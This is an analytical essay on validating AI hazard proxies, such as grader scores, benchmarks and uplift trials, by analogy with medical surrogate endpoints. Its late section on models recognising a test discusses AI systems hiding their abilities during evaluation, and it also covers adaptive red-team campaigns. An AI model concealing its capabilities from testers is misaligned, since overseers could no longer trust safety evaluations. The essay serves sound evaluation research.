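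The paper's main example is an AI agent that answers customer support requests for a company. Suppose the company rewrites the agent's instructions. It can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of requests and have another AI model, the grader, judge whether each reply solves the problem. Or it can run an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some customers get the old version and others the new one, and count the problems that stay solved for seven days without human help. The grader's score corresponds to the surrogate endpoint, and the A/B test result to the clinical endpoint. The company wants to know when it can safely skip the A/B test.

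### Four levels of validity

People who call an AI test valid may mean any of four things:

| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The grader judges single replies correctly | Agreement with human graders |
| Cross-system | The test ranks different models correctly | Comparison with people's preferences |
| Unit | Within one trial, the change affects the outcome only through the surrogate | Both measurements on the same users |
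| Trial | Effects on the score predict effects on the outcome | Many past changes with both a test result and an A/B result |

Companies usually check the first two levels, but the decision to skip an A/B test depends on the last one. The unit level applies Prentice's capture criterion to a product. Companies can rarely check this level, because the test scores replies while the A/B test measures customers.

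Schultzberg proves that unit-level and trial-level validity are independent by constructing a case of each without the other. In one case, a company makes four kinds of change equally often:

| Effect on the score | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +2 | +½ | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | −½ | −1 |

Every change here affects the outcome only through the score, so the Prentice criteria hold exactly within each trial. Yet a gain of one or two points is as likely to harm customers as to help them. In the opposite case, each change has the same effect on the outcome as on the score, so the company can predict the effect on the outcome perfectly. But each user's score is only a noisy measure of that effect, so the treatment still helps to predict the outcome after adjusting for the score, and the capture criterion fails.

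### From past changes to a decision rule

Suppose the support company has records of 200 past changes. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and measurement error adds a variance of 1. The true effects on the share of problems solved have a variance of only 0.09, and error in the A/B tests adds another 0.09. The reliability of each measurement is the share of its observed variance that is real:

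$$\frac{4}{4 + 1} = 0.8, \qquad \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.09} = 0.5.$$

If the trial-level $R^2$ is really 0.6, the raw data will show about

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

A company that looked only at the raw data would reject a fairly good test because the measurements were noisy. But the company knows roughly how noisy they were, so it can subtract the error variances and estimate the true relationship. In simulations with 200 changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, this correction cut the typical error in the estimated $R^2$ from 0.37 to 0.17.

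The corrected relationship then gives a decision rule. In the example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05, and the company measures a new change's score effect with a standard error of 1 point. If the measured effect is $x$, the predicted effect on the outcome is

$$0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5),$$

with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The company accepts a change without an A/B test if the chance that it fails to help customers is at most 10%, which requires a score gain of at least 2.94 points. It rejects a change if the chance that it would have helped is at most 10%, which means a score effect of −3.02 or lower. Everything in between goes to an A/B test.

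The rule accepts 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so the other 80% still need a trial, even with an $R^2$ of 0.6. Halving the error in the score would lower the acceptance threshold to 2.36 points. Schultzberg calls this threshold the surrogate threshold effect, after the medical measure.

A company has to estimate all these quantities from its own records, and records that are unrepresentative by chance give a bad rule. Schultzberg simulated this with a target error rate of 5% among accepted changes. The rule missed the target for 20% of simulated companies with 100 past changes and 6% of those with 400.

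### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded how often they clicked. An AI model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The analysis covered 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment.

Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected $R^2$ was only 0.023. A headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale for the change to be accepted on the rating alone, so the rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

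This is weak evidence about AI tests in general, because the rating measured how informative a headline was and the outcome was clicks. It does show that the rule can keep people from relying on a precise test of the wrong thing. The rule never accepted a change on real data, so only theory and simulation support the claim that the changes it accepts are safe.

### Biased graders, mixed classes and drift

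A biased grader can make an improvement look like a deterioration. Suppose the old support agent solves 63% of problems and the new one 65%. The grader recognises 90% of the old agent's good replies but only 87% of the new agent's, perhaps because the new agent writes in an unfamiliar style. It also wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either. The measured scores are

$$0.90 \times 63\% + 0.05 \times 37\% = 58.55\%$$

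for the old agent and

$$0.87 \times 65\% + 0.05 \times 35\% = 58.30\%$$

for the new one. A real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of a quarter of a point, and testing more replies only makes the wrong answer more precise. If the grader were equally inaccurate on both agents, the gain would merely shrink to 1.7 points. Schultzberg recommends having people grade a sample of replies from both versions to find out whether the grader treats them differently. One known cause of unequal treatment is that AI models tend to favour their own writing.

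Combining different kinds of change can create a correlation that none of them has separately. For example, one class of changes might lower both the score and the outcome by 3 on average, while another raises both by 3 on average. Within each class, the two effects vary independently, each with a variance of 1, so the score can't predict which changes in that class will have better outcomes. But plotted together, the classes form two clouds along a diagonal, and the pooled $R^2$ is 0.81.

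In a simulation, Schultzberg pooled a class of changes for which the test worked well ($R^2$ of 0.72) with one for which it barely worked (0.02). When the company applied the pooled rule to the second class, 10.6% of the changes it accepted were harmful, against a target of 5%. A company should therefore define its classes before looking at the data, for instance by separating new instructions from whole-model replacements. Schultzberg calls validating a benchmark across different models "the extreme case" of this pooling mistake, because the models differ greatly in ability and the company uses the result to judge small changes.

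The third danger is drift. Once a company accepts changes on the score alone, it no longer measures their outcomes, so it may not notice if the test stops working. Schultzberg simulated a company whose developers began to produce changes that raised the grader's score without helping customers. Among changes with large score gains, those with larger gains now had smaller benefits. The share of accepted changes that were harmful rose to 31%, although the rule was supposed to limit it to 10%. The company still ran A/B tests on borderline changes, but these looked almost normal, and monitoring them revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company also A/B tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted on the score alone, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations.

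### Few pairs exist for hazard proxies

Schultzberg's paper is about product quality, so applying its method to danger is an extrapolation. Each entry in the record would pair a difference in hazard scores with a difference in uplift measured in a randomised trial. Entries could compare a model with no model, or one model with another, but a record should not mix the two kinds of comparison.

There are very few such pairs. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in mid-2025 about 16 uplift studies the experts had run or were running. Only six studies were mainly about biology. Researchers had published nine of the 16 and did not expect to publish three because of security or commercial concerns. The median study had 110 participants.

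Even the published biology studies are hard to use for this comparison. Participants in the Active Site trial and in Zhang's study could switch between models, and Zhang added a new model halfway through, so the results are hard to attribute to any one model. Anthropic ran separate trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, which is closer to what the comparison requires. However, Zhang notes that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

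With so few pairs, even a strong correlation means little. The usual approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ pairs comes from calculating

$$\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n - 3}}$$

and converting both ends back to correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.8, which is an $R^2$ of 0.64, the intervals are:

| Pairs | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
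| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

Five pairs are therefore compatible with both an almost perfect proxy and one that has a weak correlation in the wrong direction. An observed correlation of 0.95 would rule out zero correlation, but the interval would still extend down to 0.42.

Noise in the uplift trials would make the relationship look weaker than it is. The main result of the Active Site trial has a standard error of about 0.61 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that the true uplift from different models varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 on that scale, so that a typical model helps about a third more or less than average. The reliability of such a trial would be

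$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.61^2} \approx 0.2,$$

and a true $R^2$ of 0.6 would look like 0.12 even if the hazard scores were perfectly accurate. Subtracting the noise would not rescue a small record. When the noise variance was twice the real variance, Schultzberg's corrected estimates of $R^2$ were still typically off by more than 0.2 with 200 changes.

The choice of models to study could also distort the record. If developers run uplift trials mainly on models whose scores already look worrying, the record will cover a narrow range of scores. A narrow range can weaken the correlation, but it can also make the noise-corrected estimate too high. Schultzberg gives an example in which the corrected $R^2$ is 1 when the true value is 0.6, because the correction subtracts more variance than is left in the narrowed data. Analysts can fix this if they know the rule developers used to choose the models.

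Hazard decisions also require a much lower error rate than product decisions. In the support example, reducing the tolerated risk from 10% to 0.1% would raise the acceptance threshold from 2.94 points to about 7.2, which only about one change in 700 would reach. This calculation depends heavily on rare cases that the record may not contain. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, one change in five followed a different, weaker relationship. The estimated $R^2$ was about right, but 26% of accepted changes were harmful, against a target of 10%.

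Drift would be especially hard to notice if developers released models without an uplift trial because their hazard proxy scores were low, which is equivalent to accepting a change on the test alone. To find out whether low scores still mean low uplift, a developer would have to run trials on a random sample of those models. A company that releases only a few models a year would learn this slowly.

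### Are successive models comparable trials?

The method assumes that past changes and the next one come from the same population. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper, and it is doubtful for successive frontier models. A new model often scores higher than any earlier one, so developers would have to extend the line beyond their data.

The relationship between proxy score and uplift may also be nonlinear. One piece of bad advice can ruin a long task, as it did for some volunteers in the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, so a model that is right about nearly every step may provide almost no uplift, while one that is right about every step may provide a lot. Uplift could therefore stay flat as scores rose across past models, just before it began to rise steeply.

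Another problem is that scores have risen over time along with other things that affect uplift, such as people's familiarity with AI and the quality of the tools in AI products. If uplift also rises, early and recent models will form two clouds like those in the pooling example, and almost any test on which newer models do better will seem to predict uplift. Comparing models from the same generation avoids this, but their scores may be too similar to reveal a relationship.

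The trials also change. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's repeat of a trial of AI tools for software developers. The first trial, in early 2025, had found that the tools slowed experienced developers by 20%. For the second, METR recruited a more varied group and cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated benefit too low. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made their recorded working times unreliable. A difference between the two trials' results therefore can't be attributed to better models alone.

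### Shared tasks and multi-model trials

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by testing several models in one trial, with the same tasks and randomly assigned users. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this approach. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, so the design avoids the recruitment problem in the developer trial. But the pilot compares only one pair of models, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

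A much larger trial of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. For analytical and writing tasks, Merali also had the models answer alone, and expert graders scored the models' and participants' answers on the same seven-point scale. This comes close to pairing a proxy score with an uplift result for each model, although the tasks were office work rather than hazardous ones.

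The models' own grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, but the grades of people with AI did not rise with the computing power used to train the model ($p \approx 0.85$). Those with the strongest models handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone. Across all the tasks, however, newer models did save people time, about 8% for each year of progress. Testing the models alone would have correctly indicated that AI could improve people's work, but it would have been a poor guide to which model improved it most.

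Each group had only about 40 people, so a modest relationship between the model's ability and the quality of the work could have gone undetected. The participants used a simple chat window for tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, and people with more time or practice might make better use of a strong model. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators (Merali, 2024), a tenfold increase in training computation raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The relationship therefore seems to depend on the kind of work, and a hazard proxy validated on written plans might not be valid for laboratory work.

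Thirteen models would still be a small sample. An observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.94, even before allowing for noise in each model's result. Running such a trial in a laboratory, with 76 people for each model and another 76 without AI, would cost roughly $13 million at the Active Site trial's cost per person. Computer-based tasks would be cheaper, but further from realised harm.

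Separate research groups could share the work if their trials were similar enough to combine. Paskov and colleagues' experts suggested standard libraries of tasks, agreed rules for what the comparison group may use, and fixed versions of models that remain available to later researchers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends fixing the model version and stating which people, tasks and systems a result applies to. It also notes that organisations define "uplift" differently, and that OpenAI has used the word for improvements between versions of a model instead of improvements in what people can do. Results under these two definitions should not be combined, because a record needs to keep the two kinds of comparison separate.

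Safeguards may be easier to study this way than whole models. A developer can test dozens of versions of a filter on one model and measure, for each version, an automated safety score and how often skilled testers get prohibited help. Schultzberg's method requires the changes being compared to be similar, and these changes to a filter would resemble one another much more than successive models do. However, how often testers get prohibited help is still some distance from actual harm, and the result would apply only to that class of safeguards.

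## Which medical standards transfer to AI hazard proxies?

AI developers can adopt two of medicine's standards for surrogates almost unchanged. They can state exactly what a measurement is for and choose the method of analysis before seeing the results. They can adopt four other standards in part. They cannot show that changes in a hazard proxy predict changes in actual harm, because serious harm is rare and researchers must not cause it deliberately to test a proxy.

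| Medical standard | Does it transfer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated context of use | Whole | Developers know which model, users and task they tested |
| Causal account of the path to harm | In part | It shows what a test leaves out, but experts have to guess most of the probabilities |
| Agreement with an intermediate outcome | In part | Uplift trials are feasible, but there are too few |
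| Trial-level prediction of realised harm | Not at all | There are too few attacks to measure, and nobody may stage one |
| Preregistration | Whole | It works as it does in medicine, though some plans must stay confidential |
| Confirmatory study after release | In part | A trial can measure help with laboratory work, but not deaths |
| Withdrawal | In part | A developer can shut off a model it hosts, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded |

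### Saying what a score is for

A developer can state a context of use for a hazard proxy, just as the FDA does for a surrogate. For a virology test, the developer might say that the score helps judge whether one version of a model, without its filters, gives novices written advice that is better than a search engine's. The statement would exclude trained biologists and hands-on work until someone had tested those.

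Several recent proposals include similar standards. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) tells policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of four safety benchmarks for AI agents, recommends tying each claim to particular actors, targets, model versions and populations. It found that models' rankings changed with the benchmark, and that on one benchmark a rule that labels everything unsafe scored higher than five of the models.

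An overall score can also hide a weakness in one category of harm. HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, reports a single figure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that several separate tendencies predicted models' responses to new items far better than one general tendency did. A developer therefore can't cite a good overall score as evidence that a model refuses requests about, say, chemical weapons.

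Current practice falls well short of this standard. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 34% specified which risks they left out. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. Kaur proposes a reporting template that would serve the same purpose for AI tests as the CONSORT-Surrogate checklist does for drug trials. It would include these counts, the kind of testing, and the strongest claim the result supports.

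*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to justify the assumptions behind their tests. Developers would have to argue that they had considered every relevant route to harm, that a model which fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task, and that testers had drawn out the model's full ability. Independent experts would review these arguments. The second assumption resembles Prentice's capture criterion, since both rule out effects that bypass the proxy.

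Barnett and Thiergart's rule would require developers to stop work on a high-risk system if the arguments for it were inadequate. They think many of the assumptions behind such arguments cannot currently be justified, so the rule would probably stop some work immediately. Accelerated approval is less strict, because it lets companies sell a drug while the evidence is still incomplete. Which approach suits AI depends mostly on how bad the worst errors could be, and no drug's failure could kill millions of people who never took it.

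### Tracing the path to harm

A benchmark can show that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, makes this point. Risk models are meant to estimate both by dividing a scenario into parts, such as how many people would attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

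*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to connect a benchmark to a risk model. For each part of the scenario, experts consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate how an AI model able to do each one would change the number. A new AI model's benchmark results then give a risk estimate immediately.

A causal account of this kind helps in choosing a test. For the DNA task in the Active Site trial, it would have suggested testing the plans that models give novices. However, the link from score to harm still depends on the experts' estimates.

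The arithmetic can also go wrong. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models treat the steps as independent, although a model that is good at one step is usually good at the others. Suppose an attack has two steps. Half of all models give their users a 90% chance of completing each step, and the other half give them a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages suggests that 25% of attacks succeed. The true average is

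$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}{2} = 41\%.$$

Trials of drugs for premature heartbeats showed that a plausible causal account isn't enough to validate a proxy, although it can expose a bad one. Risk models cover only the scenarios that someone thought of, so Jackson and colleagues consider many of them lower bounds on risk. These models are better suited to comparing safeguards than to showing that an AI model is safe.

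### Checking against an intermediate outcome

Researchers can compare test scores with completed laboratory work, as the Active Site trial showed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says uplift trials are most useful when other tests leave it unclear how much a model would help different attackers. This is now the case in biology. According to METR, low benchmark scores used to help rule out danger, but models now outperform experts on most of the tests.

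It is harder to decide how close the agreement must be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by features such as its complexity and the materials it needs. Researchers would first check whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on similar tasks, and only then apply the result to less similar, more dangerous ones. In their main text, Vaccaro and colleagues ask for an $R^2$ above 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. In their appendix, they ask only for a correlation of 0.25, an $R^2$ of about 0.06. Germany's IQWiG would reject a surrogate with either correlation once there were enough trials to measure it precisely.

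Vaccaro and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that a proxy is valid, based on its similarity to the target task. In their example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance. But with the same numbers, a proxy with no similarity to the target would still have a 68% chance. They chose the numbers only as an illustration and say that real ones would have to come from data. Those data would be pairs of uplift trials, which are scarce.

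### Why realised harm is out of reach

To measure a trial-level association between a proxy and realised harm, researchers would need many comparisons of people with and without access to a model, and attacks would have to be common enough to count. They can't stage attacks to create such data.

Records of past attacks are a poor substitute. Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that the usual records of software vulnerabilities don't include whether AI was involved. As attackers adopt AI, attacks made without it will also become harder to find for comparison.

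Medicine also has to make some decisions without ordinary trials. Drugs against nerve agents or anthrax cannot go through them because researchers may not expose people to these hazards. The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* explains that, under a rule adopted in 2002, the agency can approve such a drug if well-controlled animal studies show that it is reasonably likely to help people. The company must still show in humans that the drug is safe.

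This is a good precedent for relying on safe substitutes when nothing better is possible, but a weaker one for releasing AI models. The FDA uses the rule only in limited circumstances, for drugs that protect people against an existing threat. A developer that releases a model because it did badly on safe tasks may be adding to the threat.

### What 520 clean results show

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful output in a set of test prompts. Kaur calculates how much this proves. If a model gives a harmful output to a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ independent trials all come out clean is

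$$(1-p)^n.$$

For 520 trials, this chance falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A tester who sees no harmful output in 520 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the model will pass the whole test 95% of the time. To keep the chance of this false certification below 5%, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

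trials. At a true rate of 1 in 100, 299 trials are enough. Kaur therefore rejects the view that clean results are worthless. They are informative about common failures and nearly uninformative about rare ones.

The number of trials needed also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, the clean trials must together cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If a safe model's harm rate is half that of an unsafe one, this takes 915 clean trials when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

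These figures assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt. If a set of 520 prompts includes ten versions of each, and a model's responses to versions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the set provides about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

Even a perfectly run test of this kind puts an upper limit only on the rate of harmful outputs for prompts like those in the test. If all 520 prompts are in English, a model could score 0 out of 520 and still fail half the time in another language. Kaur shows that, without some assumption connecting test prompts to real ones, a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs in use.

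A rate also doesn't measure how many people ask. At a rate of 0.57%, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful outputs. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. By this calculation, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, would produce hateful content about six times as often as content about self-harm. Its failure rate on test prompts was about twice as high for hateful content (4.9% against 2.2%), and users asked for such content nearly three times as often.

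The product still measures how often people are exposed to harmful text, not how often anyone is injured. Most people who receive a dangerous answer will do nothing with it, but a capable attacker may need only one. Running more test prompts cannot show how many such attackers there are or whether they would succeed.

### Asking experts to fill the gap

Nobody can measure how uplift affects the number of attacks, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this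 until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

Parry and colleagues, at the same institute, then linked the risk to uplift instead of test scores. Their 77 forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the Active Site results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices with AI and 5% of novices without it completed the core tasks. This fivefold uplift would only roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than skill.

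Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached broadly similar figures with an explicit causal model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. In this model, if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the annual risk of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% intervals are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after. These figures don't independently confirm the institute's, because Righetti used data from a forecasting survey and had the institute's help in running one.

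These estimates help show where experts disagree and which trial results would change their minds, but they are much weaker evidence than outcome data. Experts in the earlier survey said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched top virologists. AI had already done so when Parry and colleagues ran the later survey, yet the median answer was 0.3%. The groups and questions differed, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, but reliable estimates should be closer. In the later survey, the middle half of first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second round, after forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's answers, although they could have converged on a wrong number.

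Most importantly, it will take a very long time to correct the estimates by observing events. The chance of 20 years without an outbreak is 94% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 87% if it is 0.7%, so two decades of waiting would barely distinguish the two. By contrast, CAST took only two years to show that cardiologists were wrong about premature heartbeats.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration transfers easily to AI. It means publishing or depositing a study's plan before collecting the data, so that researchers can't choose the most convenient analysis afterwards. Hong and colleagues preregistered the Active Site trial, so readers can distinguish its planned comparison from the analysis they added later.

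The same discipline suits ordinary benchmark tests. Kaur recommends that developers register which harms they will test for, what rate they want to be able to detect, how they will choose prompts and what result would change their decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that evaluators should agree during test design on the level at which a capability counts as dangerous, not debate it once they have the results. By then, a company with a finished model has a strong reason to set the level higher.

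Publishing a study plan could reveal dangerous methods, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep confidential registries and have independent experts review each plan before the study begins.

Researchers disagree more about what the plan should say. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of $p < 0.005$ for new claims about AI's effects, because early false findings set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the usual 0.05 because they worry more about missing a danger. The stricter threshold requires about 50% more participants for the same 95% chance of detecting a given effect.

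The choice matters less if nobody treats a non-significant result as reassurance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers state beforehand how much uplift would be a safety concern, such as the fivefold uplift they give as an example, and then check whether the data rule it out. The Active Site trial's data rule out a fivefold uplift, but not a doubling.

### Confirming a proxy after release

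In its February 2026 post, METR proposes running large uplift trials about twice a year. Developers would continue to run cheap benchmarks on every new model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks still predicted uplift. A trial for every release would be impractical because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

METR considers skilled staff a scarcer resource than money, so cost is not the main obstacle to running trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's estimates for creating two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can reuse a benchmark, but METR says models usually beat a new one within months, after which it can no longer rule out danger. A trial's costs are mostly fixed, so adding another model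 is fairly cheap, although each model still needs enough participants for a precise result.

The proposal resembles accelerated approval. In both, a quick measurement supports a provisional decision, and a slower trial checks that decision while people are using the product. METR also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, much as the FDA wants a confirmatory trial underway before it approves a drug.

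METR's proposed trials would confirm less than the best confirmatory drug trials, which measure survival or another clinical endpoint. METR's trials would measure laboratory work, so they would replace a distant proxy with a closer one. The FDA can set a deadline for a company's trial and withdraw the drug's approval if the company ignores it. METR suggests that companies could pool money for the trials or that government institutes could run them, but neither arrangement would by itself oblige anyone to act on the results.

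The risks also fall on different people. A patient who takes a drug under accelerated approval is seriously ill and may benefit from it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. This is a reason to require more evidence before a model's provisional release than the FDA requires for accelerated approval of a cancer drug.

METR limits its proposal to releases that developers can reverse. If a company hosts a model on its own computers and a later trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards. A few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails if the release is permanent, the possible harm is too great, or the next trial is too far away.

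### Keeping the validation up to date

A blood-pressure drug is the same molecule twenty years after its trial, but an AI model may no longer exist when someone reads the findings about it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats each trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. Yu and colleagues add that even a small change in a model's standing instructions can alter its safety scores, so developers should record the exact wording of those instructions as well as the model version.

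Regular trials could validate the test rather than any single model. If higher scores on the same test went with more uplift in several successive trials, developers would have some reason to trust the next model's score. METR also suggests a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting participants and add new models as companies release them.

This would help, but slowly. At two trials a year, each comparing one pair of models, it would take five years to get ten comparisons, which is still too few to measure a correlation well. The same model could also provide more uplift a year after its trial. METR warns that trials may underestimate what a model can do in practice, because novices take time to learn to use it and other companies later build tools that make it more useful.

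### Withdrawing a model or a test

A company can cut off access to a model it hosts within hours, whereas a contested drug withdrawal can take months or years. The company can also keep the model available and block only certain uses, much as the FDA can narrow a drug's label.

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download it and run their own copy. Nor can they recall copies that thieves have taken. They can withdraw a hosted model, but users keep any plans they have already saved. The evidence gathered before an open-weight release therefore has to be sufficient by itself, because no later trial can lead to a withdrawal.

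Withdrawing a proxy is also technically feasible. Once every new model outperforms the experts on a test, the test score no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, and the developer should stop citing it as evidence about danger. A developer that states a proxy's context of use at the start could also state what would end that use, such as a score above the expert average or an uplift trial that contradicts the test.

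### When attackers adapt

Unlike diseases, attackers can read test results and look for whatever the testers missed. Medicine has a partial parallel in microbes that evolve resistance to drugs. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models describe a single likely attack against a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month.

Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another much more than the queries. But the queries were mostly ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

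A better answer is to let the testers adapt too. In an adaptive campaign, skilled testers change their approach after each refusal, as an attacker would. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign gets harmful help from a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

$$\frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}.$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If a dangerous model fails on 1 in 1,000 fixed prompts and an acceptable one on half as many, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same evidence. But a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a campaign informative. If the testers also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third.

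To estimate $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur says that companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A positive control can show that the testers are competent, but not that they will think of everything thousands of attackers will try over the following year. The experts in Jackson and colleagues' paper wanted frequently updated risk models but doubted that the field has enough people to update them.

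### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a drug, which has the same chemical effects inside and outside a trial, an AI model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Positive controls then make a clean result look stronger than it is. Suppose testers succeed against the control 90% of the time, but a dangerous model has a 50% chance of recognising the test and hiding its ability throughout. With $q_0$ still at 0.1, a failed campaign would divide the odds of danger by only 1.6 instead of nine. A second failed campaign would add no evidence of safety, because a model that hid its ability the first time would do so again.

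Concealed ability is less of a problem when the hazard is misuse by people, because testers need to get only as much out of a model as an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers can give testers advantages the public lacks. Testers can use a version without safety training, or train the model further on the task. A model that hid its ability from testers but still helped attackers would have to tell the two apart, which is harder when the tests use ordinary questions from real novices.

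Matching an attacker's skill is not enough when testers are looking for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, because the model would not have to show its ability to any user before acting. Testers would have to find nearly everything the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify the claim that they had.

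## What do the drug failures warn about overtrusting AI proxies?

Hazard proxies can fail in much the same three ways as the surrogates in the drug trials. They can be off the causal path, miss harm that takes another path, or stop being meaningful outside the usual range. Researchers have observed some of these failures in AI and only suspect others. The comparison fits safeguards best because developers adopt them to improve a measurement, as doctors do with drugs.

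### Scores that miss what limits an attacker

Suppressing premature heartbeats saved no lives, probably because they were only a sign of a damaged heart. Similarly, a high biology score may be only a sign that a model is broadly knowledgeable, and something else may limit what an attacker can do with the model.

In the Active Site trial, models with expert-level virology scores gave novices no clear advantage in completing laboratory work, partly because they gave bad advice that the usual tests had not revealed. Anyone who had judged the danger by the scores alone would probably have overestimated it, at least for novices in mid-2025.

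OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, points to a related gap in existing tests. Many use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. Everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, so a model that interprets published data well could still misread everyday results. OpenAI wrote 100 routine laboratory tasks to measure this.

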